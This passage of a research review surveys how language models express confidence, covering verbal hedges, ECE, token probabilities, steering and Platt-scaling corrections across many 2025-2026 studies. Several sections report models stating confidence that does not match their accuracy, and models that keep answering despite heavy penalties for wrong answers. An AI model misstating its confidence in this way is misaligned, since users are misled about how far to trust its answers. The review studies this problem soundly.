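
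A drawback of the new ECE is that it counts vagueness as miscalibration. A model that always says "maybe" and is right exactly half the time has an ECE of zero if "maybe" means 0.5. If "maybe" instead means Beta(2, 2), the example distribution that Wang's team gives for it, the model's ECE is about 0.19, and no other accuracy would lower it. This is defensible, since a reader who takes "maybe" as 30% ends up with the wrong belief. But readers can no longer tell from a high ECE whether the model used the wrong phrase or the phrase is vague.

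### Changing the phrase instead of the number

Wang's team corrects calibration by changing a model's words, for example by replacing 30% of the uses of "likely" with "maybe", whereas engineers correct a classifier by changing its probabilities. For each pair of phrases, the team calculates how much the ECE would rise or fall if one replaced the other. They then search for the set of replacements that minimizes the sum of these changes plus a penalty for altering the overall mix of phrases too much. This is called an optimal transport problem because such problems were first about moving material between places at the lowest cost.

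The method also works on people. The team collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports from a Boston hospital and used the more detailed CT scans to judge the radiologists' wording in the X-ray reports. The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used weak phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used strong ones such as "likely". For fluid in the lungs, the method recommended replacing "present" and "likely" with "may". A radiologist dictating a report can follow that advice but has little use for a formula that turns 0.80 into 0.71. Wang and colleagues warn against following it blindly, because a doctor would learn nothing from a report that said "maybe" about everything.

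For language models, GPT-4o wrote a list of 12 phrases with a curve for each. Three models, since replaced by newer ones, had to choose from this list when answering questions from SciQ and TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. The ECEs below use the average of each curve, so vagueness does not raise them:

| Model and questions | Stated probability | Phrases | Phrases after replacement |
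|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Replacing the phrases helped where they were badly calibrated and made results slightly worse where they were already good. Converting the phrases to numbers and correcting the numbers worked about as well, and the team does not claim that replacement is better. The gains on TruthfulQA came mostly from lowering confidence overall. After replacement, all three models had a Brier score of 0.21 on that dataset, slightly better than the 0.22 to 0.23 a model would have scored by always giving its own accuracy, about 34%, as its confidence.

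In a separate comparison, Wang's team replaced GPT-4o's list with phrases and curves from the 2019 survey, and calibration got worse. On SciQ, GPT-4o's ECE was 0.20 with the survey's list and 0.11 with its own. The team concludes that it is better to let a model propose its phrases and rely on its own understanding of them. That conclusion would be wrong for a product aimed at people, who have never seen GPT-4o's list and will read "likely" in their own way.

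Claude and Gemini also did better with GPT-4o's list, so the advantage may come from the words it contains or from the width of the curves.

### Ratings for whole sentences

Lists of 12 or 17 phrases cover little of what models write and miss hedges such as "the name that comes to mind is Curie, though I wouldn't bet on it". For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues therefore collected ratings for whole sentences. GPT-5, Grok 3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote answers to 200 questions at five levels of confidence, from high to completely uncertain. Crowdworkers rated 10,000 of these sentences from 0 to 100, five times each.

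The team then kept only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. It identified workers who had followed the instruction to rate refusals zero, calculated their average rating at each of the five levels, and discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from that average. Only 1,622 sentences still had the required three ratings, and 988 of those sentences came from the "moderate" level.

Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, since some workers scored refusals at 100. But discarding three-quarters of the ratings for being far from the average also removes real disagreement between readers. The remaining scores describe how a fairly uniform group reads hedges, and they are tied to the level of confidence the models were told to express.

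The team used these data to train a mapper, a small language model that turns a sentence into a confidence score. Its mean squared error on the 1,622 sentences was 50.7, or a typical error of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-5 was typically off by about 14 points when asked directly for a score, and 17 when given the instructions from Yona's team. The mapper had an advantage, because its training ratings had passed through the same filter as the test ratings. It was also much faster, scoring one set of questions in 1.3 seconds, compared with about 11 minutes for GPT-5.

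Tao and colleagues used the mapper to score the hedges of current models. Asking GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B to hedge when uncertain lowered the ECE and raised the AUROC on all three sets of questions. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's ECE fell from 0.484 to 0.342 and its AUROC rose from 0.759 to 0.808. Its stated confidence had a lower ECE, 0.289, and the same AUROC.

### From probabilities to words

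All these methods infer a number from words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested the reverse in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*. They gave nine models 100 simulated estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood or an allergic reaction, and asked for one phrase from a list of seven, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". A second list, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain", described how firm the forecast was. Because the prompt supplied the probability, a model could not choose a bad phrase because it had misjudged its own knowledge.

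The paper's "calibration score" measures whether a model gives stronger phrases to higher numbers, and it is lower if the model leaves some phrases unused. It does not compare confidence with accuracy. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input. The next best were two Qwen3 models, with 0.78 and 0.70. GPT-5.4 differed from published ranges for the phrases, including the IPCC's, by 0.08 on average, and seven other models differed by 0.24 to 0.41. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only 0.01.

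Most models changed their choice of phrase with the subject, but not in any consistent direction, and GPT-5.4 hardly changed its choice. Scores did not improve when the prompt stated the most likely value, which the models otherwise had to work out from the 100 estimates. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in choosing the words.

No model scored above 0.40 for the firmness of the forecast, and all used only a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because a model that used only three of the seven phrases, even in perfect order, would score at most 0.56 or 0.65, depending on the penalty. The forecasts were also all fairly firm, with a standard deviation of no more than about 7 percentage points, so there was little reason to use all seven phrases. When the team measured firmness by the variance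 of the forecast, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

GPT-5.4 can apply a standard scale of likelihood almost perfectly when it is given the probability and the list of terms, but a model answering a question in its own words is given neither.

### The model's own dictionary

A model might use hedges differently from people but consistently, in which case an analyst could learn its dictionary. Liu and Cohan tested this with what they call marker internal confidence. For a given model, phrase and set of questions, it is the average internal confidence of all the sentences in which the model used that phrase:

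$$\mathrm{MIC}=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s\,\ni\,E}\mathrm{conf}_M(s)$$

Here $E$ is the phrase, $S$ is the number of sentences $s$ that contain it, and $\mathrm{conf}_M(s)$ is measured by checking $s$ against 20 further answers. Having no hedge counts as a phrase too. The definition does not use surveys of human readers. The study covers 13 models and 11 datasets.

To see whether the dictionary holds, Liu and Cohan used the averages from one set of sentences to predict the internal confidence of others. Within the same task, the predictions were off by 0.12 on average over the 13 models. When the averages came from a different task, the error rose to 0.20. They also checked whether the phrases keep the same order from task to task, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if it is unrelated. A selection:

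| Model | Error, same task | Error, different task | Rank correlation | Rank correlation without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Leaving out the unhedged sentences lowers the correlation for 11 of the 13 models, so most of the apparent consistency in the order came from whether a model hedged at all. Its choice between "probably" and "possibly" was much less informative.

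The same hedge can stand for very different levels of confidence on different tasks. When Qwen3-32B wrote "likely", its average internal confidence was 0.57 on SimpleQA and 0.96 on SciQ. Even its "possibly" on SciQ, at 0.86, stood for much higher confidence than its "likely" on SimpleQA. Within a single task, the hedges could be almost interchangeable. On SelfAware, which includes unanswerable questions, six hedges from "probably" to "possibly" all had averages between 0.88 and 0.92. An analyst who ignored the hedge and always predicted 0.91 would have done about as well there, so low error within a task does not necessarily mean that the choice of hedge was informative.

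These shifts could occur even if the model applied the same rule to every task. A model that wrote "likely" whenever its confidence was above 0.5 would have a higher average on easy questions than on hard ones. Consistent with this, the averages tended to be higher on tasks where the models were more accurate. But such a rule would be too loose to be useful, and the analyst would still need a separate dictionary for every task.

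Telling four models that they had "high metacognitive sensitivity" made the averages for different hedges even more alike, although this kind of prompt had made wording more faithful by human standards.

### Using a fixed table

A fixed table of phrases is still good enough for some purposes. AUROC depends only on the order of the phrases, and readers largely agree that "almost certain" is stronger than "likely". ECE depends on the numbers, but if each phrase has its own bin and no number in the table is off by more than 10 points, the ECE cannot be off by more than 0.10. When Tao's team asked models to hedge on SimpleQA, the ECE was 0.630 for gpt-oss-120b and 0.193 for Qwen3-235B, a difference that no reasonable reading of the hedges would remove. GPT-5-mini's ECE was 0.342 for its hedges and 0.289 for its stated confidence, a difference small enough for the choice of table to matter. An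 analyst can check whether it does by computing the ECE with low, middle and high readings of each phrase, taken from a survey of the intended readers.

No such range of readings would recover a model's internal confidence from its hedges, because the same word can stand for 0.57 on one task and 0.96 on another. To recover it, an analyst has to fit a new table for each model and task, using many sampled answers, and a user who sees only "likely" does not have that table. The IPCC experiments suggest writing the number next to the word. This would tell the reader what probability the word is meant to convey, but the model would still have to choose the right number, and models asked for numbers tend to write 95%.

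## Whether a model has one internal confidence to report

When two estimates of a model's internal confidence disagree, at least one may be wrong, or the model may have no single internal confidence to measure. In the second case, whether the confidence it expresses counts as faithful would depend on which estimate the analyst chose.

### Five estimates and their assumptions

Researchers estimate internal confidence in five main ways. Each needs an assumption to turn something observable into a confidence. (Activations, in the third row, are the numbers that a network's layers pass to one another.)

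| Estimate | What the analyst does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Reads the probability of the answer's tokens | An answer the model is likely to write is one it treats as likely to be true |
| Probability of "True" | Shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of "True" | Checking an answer draws on the same information as producing it |
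| Hidden-state probe | Trains a small classifier to predict something, such as whether the answer is right, from the activations | The network itself uses the information that the probe finds |
| Sampling agreement | Asks the question many times and counts matching answers | The answers vary because the model is uncertain, and for no other reason |
| Choice under penalty | Sets a penalty for wrong answers and records when the model declines to answer | The model chooses whatever earns the most points on average |

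Sampling agreement can understate or overstate a model's confidence. A model asked to name a city in France may answer "Paris", "Lyon" or "Nice" in different samples without doubting that all three are French. Counting only contradictions as disagreement, as Yona's team did, limits this problem. Overstatement is harder to fix, because a model that always gives its best guess, as with the coloured balls, has an agreement of 1 however unsure it is.

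Choices under penalty resemble the way economists infer people's beliefs from the bets they accept. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points and declining scores zero. With confidence $c$, answering is worth $c-\lambda(1-c)$ on average, so the model should answer only when

$$c>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A model that answers when the penalty for a wrong answer is 4 but declines when it is 9 has a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, provided its choices maximise its expected points.

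### Three estimates of the same reasoning

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* compared three estimates on the same text. The study covered seven models and five sets of problems in mathematics, science, law and general reasoning. It scored the decisiveness of each step in a model's chain of thought, then estimated the internal confidence behind the step in three ways:

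- DeepConf looks at the five most probable tokens at each position and gives a higher score when one of them dominates.
- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines the probabilities of the written tokens, using hidden states to pick out links with the previous step, and blends the result with the confidence of earlier steps.
- The sampling method restarts the reasoning just before a step, ten times, and counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step.

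Some of the results for two of the models, where AIME is a mathematics competition:

| Model and problems | Accuracy | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, all five sets | 0.499 | 0.717 | 0.730 | 0.766 | 0.682 |
| QwQ-32B, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |
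| QwQ-32B, all five sets | 0.585 | 0.628 | 0.813 | 0.694 | 0.760 |

On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-8B's wording is too decisive according to the RCC and sampling estimates of its confidence, but not decisive enough according to DeepConf. QwQ-32B is the more confident model overall by RCC and sampling, while DeepSeek-R1-8B is more confident by DeepConf. DeepSeek-R1-8B has higher faithfulness scores than QwQ-32B with RCC (0.771 against 0.734) and DeepConf (0.784 against 0.759), but a slightly lower score with sampling (0.660 against 0.674).

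Part of this disagreement comes from the scales. DeepConf averages −ln of the five probabilities and divides the result by 8, a number chosen to fit the range of early results. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and the four others share the rest equally, the score is only 0.60. A DeepConf score of 0.909 is therefore not a probability of 90.9%, and the difference between it and a decisiveness of 0.834 means little.

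Rank correlations avoid the problem of scale, but they also differ between estimators. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness had an average correlation of 0.631 with DeepConf and only 0.104 with sampling. These figures compare each estimate with the wording, not with the other estimates. DeepConf may match the wording well because it measures how predictable the wording is, while sampling may count a different but valid next step as a sign of doubt. The paper suggests that models may have no single uncertainty signal independent of the estimator. Its results are consistent with this, but estimators that measure different things would disagree even if models had such a signal.

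A comparison of models before and after reasoning training is easier to interpret because two estimates of token-based confidence agree. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on long chains of thought written by another model, its answers to graduate-level science questions became more hesitant, with decisiveness falling from 0.804 to 0.463. Yet both confidence estimates rose, RCC from 0.841 to 0.888 and DeepConf from 0.739 to 0.787. The MetaFaith prompt with a list of hedges, which had helped ordinary models, left the average faithfulness of reasoning models about the same.

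### The same answer after different prompts

Even a single estimate can give very different values for one answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and recomputed the token probability after different prompts. The averages over their 20 combinations of model and question set were:

| Confidence score | Average | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
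| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The two token scores have almost the same ECE, but for opposite reasons. The average token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt, which asked for a guess and its probability. The AUROC shows that the prompt also changed how token probability ranked the answers. Stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than one token score and worse than the other, so which signal looks better depends on the prompt a researcher chooses.

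Most of the shift in AUROC came from the instruction to give a short guess, which removed the advantage of stated confidence without mentioning confidence. One likely reason is the problem of paraphrases, since a chat model may be about to answer a bare question with a full sentence. If so, the low value of 0.149 is a poor measurement, not evidence that the model lacks an internal confidence. When a system uses the token probability to decide whether to give an answer, Kim and Kang advise reading it under the prompt that produced that answer.

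Stated confidence, by contrast, depended more on how an answer was written than on whether it was right, which makes it a poor report of the model's belief in the answer. Kim and Kang inserted answers they had chosen into the model's reply and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions with several accepted forms of the answer, using the standard form instead of the first listed alternative raised stated confidence by 0.114, although both were correct. Replacing another model's wrong answer with the right one raised it by only 0.056. When a model had answered wrongly, it gave its own answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

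They turned these results into a checklist for anyone who compares the two kinds of confidence. A report should include:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer, and confirmation that the confidence and the right-or-wrong label both refer to that answer
- the complete text before the answer when the token probability was read, including the chat formatting
- how the token probabilities were combined, and the rule for marking answers correct
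- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside the ECE, the method of computing the ECE, and confidence intervals for the difference between the signals
- the source and exact wording of any answer supplied to the model.

The main experiments tested short answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The shift also appeared in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters, but chain-of-thought reasoning and long answers remain untested.

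### Thirty models

A broader comparison found little connection between stated and internal confidence on individual questions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on eight classification tasks and two question-answering tasks. For classification, they compared a stated confidence from 0 to 10 with the softmax probability of the chosen option. The two measures' averages for each combination of task, model and prompt had a correlation of 0.483, but the correlation across individual questions averaged only 0.135.

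Both signals could still reflect a single belief despite such a weak correlation, but both would have to be poor measures of it. If two measures each correlate at 0.37 with the same quantity and their errors are independent, they correlate with each other at only 0.14.

Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, meaning that information is lost between the network and the text. Models often stated high confidence in nearly every answer. When stated confidence varied more, it tended to correlate more strongly with internal confidence but also to differ more from it in value, so the greater variety helped with ranking but not with calibration. Internal confidence had a similar problem, because the option probabilities of instruction-tuned models often clustered near 1.

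Criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks in the prompt all raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the option probabilities. Telling models to reflect the probabilities in their final layer made no significant difference. Removing the request for a confidence had little effect on the option probabilities, so asking for one does not seem to have disturbed them.

The stated numbers still contained some useful information. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, a majority vote among 16 sampled answers was right 73.1% of the time, and weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. The weighted vote also used a different prompt, which may explain part of the gain.

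### Standing by an answer

A model's later behaviour gives another way to find out what its stated confidence measures. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, first had models answer a question and, in a separate step, state their confidence. Only afterwards did he show them the answer again and ask whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". He then computed how well the original confidence predicted each outcome:

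$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}}-\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that confidence predicts whether the model will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Four models without reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. $\Delta$ was between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and question set when confidence was stated on a ten-step verbal scale. $\Delta$ was near zero or negative in seven of the eight for token probabilities corrected by temperature scaling. Token probabilities were also better at identifying right answers, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal scale. $\Delta$ for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations of four reasoning models and four benchmarks.

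$\Delta$ could be positive simply because a model declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 50%. Its confidence would then predict abstention perfectly, however well it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore subtracted the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

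The same result would follow if the model had misjudged some answers. Someone who wrongly thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so confidently and also bet on it. Their confidence predicts their bets better than it predicts the truth, but it is still a belief about the truth. Kumaran accepts that stated confidence may count as a subjective estimate of correctness. His experiment shows that stated confidence does not work like the token probability, but leaves open whether what stated confidence adds to that probability is a mistaken belief or a separate tendency to commit to an answer.

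He also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations after it had answered but before it saw the question about abstaining. One probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. This gap is not very surprising, because the network makes the decision itself, whereas correctness depends on facts it may not have. The probes' directions in the activations are more informative, because they were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. The activations therefore contained information about what the model would do that was largely separate from their information about whether it was right.

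### Confidence as a cause of abstention

Kumaran then tested for causal effects with activation steering, which involves adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations and observing how the output changes. He took the pattern that distinguished high from low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with the corresponding pattern for token probability. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence with the remaining pattern made it abstain more often. Steering with the part specific to token probability also changed how often it abstained, so the two signals have at least partly separate effects on the decision to abstain.

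Earlier work had suggested that models use confidence when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found that confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as other factors they tested, such as the subject of the question. Stated confidence and token probability each helped predict abstention, but neither captured all the information about confidence in the model's activations.

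The steering experiment by Kumaran and colleagues on Gemma 3 27B is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the pattern they added was defined partly by the probability of abstaining. They built it from cases in which the best answer was either much more probable or only slightly more probable than the option to abstain. Adding the pattern could therefore change abstention directly, whether or not it represented confidence. The later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids this problem because its patterns came from a stage at which the model could not abstain.

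### When mistakes become expensive

If choices reveal belief, raising the penalty for mistakes should show how sure a model is. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models released in 2025 that a wrong answer would cost between 0.1 and 100 points, while a right one would earn a single point. They expected the models to decline more questions as the penalty rose, but the models went on answering nearly everything. Some results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more:

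| Model | Stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Score, model's own decisions | Score, threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.670 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.506 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.761 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.91. If it answers at a confidence of 0.5, it loses an average of 4.5 points per answer. In the last column, a program applied the right threshold to the model's stated confidence and overrode the model's decision when the two disagreed. The scores in both columns are scaled for the size of the penalty.

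Stated confidence also stayed about the same as the penalty for mistakes rose. Wang and colleagues count this as a lack of awareness of the penalty, but it is the correct behaviour, since the penalty does not change the probability that an answer is right. The models' failure was in deciding when to answer. Applying the threshold improved every model's score, which the paper presents as evidence that the stated confidences are useful. On this exam, though, the gains came mostly from answering less often, and a program that declined every question would have scored zero, better than any of the ten models even with the threshold.

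GPT-5 nano went on answering even when a wrong answer lost 100 points. If its choices are taken literally as a measure of belief, it was more than 99% confident in nearly every answer, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%. A simpler explanation is that these models strongly tend to answer and don't maximise points, in which case their choices cannot measure their confidence. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

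In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, models did abstain according to their confidence. The prompt in one stage of those experiments gave an explicit threshold, whereas Wang's team gave only the penalty, so the models had to work out the threshold themselves. This difference may explain much of the conflict, although the two teams also used different models and questions.

### Changing stated confidence from inside

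In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a network that make it overstate its confidence. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which answered a question and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, the team reran the rating step with the correct answer substituted and compared the activations. They measured the bias toward high ratings by subtracting the average logit of low ratings, such as 10 and 25, from that of high ratings, such as 80 and 99.

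A small set of components in the middle and late layers accounted for most of this preference. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74 to 79% of the preference on two sets of factual questions. The important components were mostly the same across all three question sets and only partly overlapped with those that retrieve facts. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a general bias towards high confidence in whatever answer the model has given, largely regardless of whether it is right. However, they searched for the components using only cases in which substituting the right answer sharply lowered confidence, so they may have found what makes a model more confident in its own wrong answers than in the right ones. That need not be the source of all its overconfidence.

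Interventions on the top ten components nevertheless improved calibration on the full sets of questions. On PopQA, steering reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. The best Brier scores fell from 0.430 to 0.130 and from 0.495 to 0.146. Most of that improvement could have come from lowering every stated confidence by the same amount. If the models were overconfident at every level, subtracting the average excess from each stated confidence would have given Brier scores of about 0.19 and 0.17. The interventions did somewhat better, but they don't show that the network contained a much more accurate confidence than the one it stated.

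According to Zhao and colleagues, Ziwei Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that verbal uncertainty, or how unsure a model's text sounds, is a linear feature. It corresponds to a direction in the activations, so a researcher can make the text sound more or less sure by pushing the activations along that direction. Ji's team used such interventions to reduce hallucinations. They also predicted hallucinations from the mismatch between verbal uncertainty and semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. The mismatch can help with prediction only if the two measures contain different information.

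### One bad report or several signals

One reading of these results is that a model has a usable internal signal, which an analyst can measure, but reports it badly in words. Three findings support this reading. In Kumaran's models without reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. In Zhang's study, the stated numbers clustered near the top of the scale. The reasoning-trained Llama began to sound hesitant while its token-based confidence rose slightly.

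The other reading is that a model has several signals and no single belief behind them. The best evidence comes from Kumaran, who removed from stated confidence what it shared with token probability and found that the remainder predicted the model's decisions but not whether its answers were correct. If both signals were noisy measures of the same belief, the remainder should still have predicted correctness a little. If stated confidence instead reports a real but often mistaken belief, token probability must measure something else, since it lacks the part of that belief that drives the decision. Either way, the model has at least two signals. The steering results on Gemma 4 also support this reading, as do the incompatible probabilities that models give to related questions in separate chats.

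Disagreement between estimators is weaker evidence for the second reading, because changing the prompt or using an arbitrary scale can produce it. The evidence from inside networks is also narrow, since it comes mainly from two Gemma models and two 3-billion-parameter models. Subject to those limits, the results fit several overlapping signals better than one hidden number, and at least one of those signals is good enough to flag some mistakes.

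The two readings are compatible, since a model can have a useful confidence signal that it reports badly and have other signals too. But a developer who wants the model's wording to reflect its internal confidence has to choose which signal the wording should follow. For a medical assistant, it makes sense to choose the signal that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone supervising a program that acts on its own answers may care more about the signal that predicts when it will act.

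## Whether expressed confidence can be corrected as softmax probabilities can

Temperature scaling works on a classifier because it changes the probabilities without changing the answers. A developer can correct a stated confidence in much the same way, by replacing "95%" with a lower number after the model has written it. Correcting a hedge requires rewriting the sentence, and changing what the model writes in the first place requires further training. A correction that matches confidence to accuracy may still fail to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, or may move the wording away from the model's internal confidence.

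### Remapping stated numbers

Suppose a model answers 200 held-out questions. It writes "95%" on 100 of them and gets 75 right, and it writes "80%" on the other 100 and gets 45 right, so its ECE is 0.275. If a program replaces every 95% with 75% and every 80% with 45%, the ECE falls to zero. The AUROC stays at 0.66 because the ranking of the answers by confidence has not changed.

Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. Applied to a stated confidence $c$, it divides the logit, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, by $T$ and turns the result back into a probability. Any confidence above 50% has a positive logit, which stays positive after the division, so 80% can approach 50% but never reach 45%. Platt scaling, which John Platt proposed in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, adds a second constant:

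$$g(c)=\sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(c)+b\bigr)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a logit back into a probability. With $a=0.83$ and $b=-1.36$, the formula corrects a stated confidence of 95% to 75%, and 80% to 45%. If $a$ is positive, a higher stated confidence always gets a higher corrected confidence.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves both points and tests them on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA and the harder part of ARC, with 200 from each set aside to fit the corrections. A selection:

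| Model and questions | Accuracy | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, ARC | 0.255 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.516 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.692 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.581 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

In eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the temperature search reached its upper limit of 100 and still left a large error, as the theory predicts. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six combinations, and Qwen2.5-14B, which was already well calibrated on ARC, got slightly worse there after Platt scaling. These full results contradict Shen's claim that Platt scaling improved calibration every time and always beat temperature scaling.

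Gemma 3 1B improves the most, but its corrected confidences are the least useful. Its AUROC is close to chance, so a reader can learn little more from them than that about one answer in four is right. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, a 2026 study of questions about medical images, justifies this kind of correction on the grounds that the order of the confidences may be informative even when their values are wrong. For most of Shen's models, however, the order was barely informative.

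Shen also looked for a confidence threshold above which a system could give answers without a human check, requiring 95% certainty that no more than 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%. Platt scaling could not have helped, because any threshold on the new scale selects the same answers as the corresponding threshold on the old one.

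A correction also depends on the questions used to fit it. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. In the invented example, if the model were given easier questions on which its "95%" and "80%" matched its accuracy, the correction would raise the ECE from 0 to 0.275. A new prompt can also make the correction inaccurate. If the prompt makes the model write "80%" on answers it used to mark "95%", the program will display 45% for answers that are still right 75% of the time.

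*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found, in experiments with mathematics questions, that a calibration map fitted to token probabilities may transfer from one dataset or model to another but not in the reverse direction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling lowered the Brier scores of four untrained models by 0.077 to 0.102 and those of three trained models by at most 0.007. The paper treats this as an estimate of how much a correction could achieve, not as a practical method, because it needed labelled examples from the target field.

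Remapping cannot make stated confidence change with the evidence. The formula's only input is the stated number, so if a model outputs "95%" after one source supports a claim and "95%" again after a second source contradicts it, both corrected numbers will be the same.

### Rewriting the hedges

Replacing some uses of "likely" with "maybe" corrects hedges one phrase at a time. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that rewrites the whole response. Suppose a model has answered a question 20 times, and 14 of the answers agree with the one the user will see.

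The method first turns sampling agreement into a beta distribution, here Beta(14, 6), which has a mean of 0.7. It can also start from the token probabilities of the agreeing answers, or from ratings of how confident the original wording sounds, with three small language models each rating it three times. When it uses these ratings, the width of the distribution represents disagreement between the models. With sampling agreement, the width does not represent such disagreement, because the two parameters always add up to the number of samples.

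Platt scaling then corrects the mean and leaves the sum of the Beta distribution's parameters unchanged. If answers with a mean of 0.7 are right only half the time, Beta(14, 6) becomes Beta(10, 10).

The method matches the new curve to words using a lexicon of hedges supplied by Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. To give each hedge its own curve, gpt-oss-20b put it into a series of statements that nobody could check, and the three small models rated how confident the results sounded. The method selects the 30 hedges whose means are closest to the target's, then narrows these to the five whose whole curves are closest. Finally, gpt-oss-20b rewrites the response using those five hedges.

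Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models, using questions from MMLU, TruthfulQA and the reading test SQuAD 2.0, and fitted the correction on the first 30% of each set. With sampling agreement as the signal, the correction reduced the ECE of the wording by 45 to 59% on the rest of the same set. A correction fitted on one of the other two sets reduced it by 30 to 62%, so transfer worked better here than the example of the 200 questions would suggest. They explain that a correction from another set can do better than a local one if both sets err in the same direction and the local error is too weak to learn from. The method also beat asking the model to hedge.

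These readers were simulated by the three models that scored the rewritten answers. The same models had defined what each hedge meant, so the test favors answers that use hedges as they do. Yeh's team checked the models against human ratings collected by Tao's group, but that group had already discarded most of the ratings far from the average.

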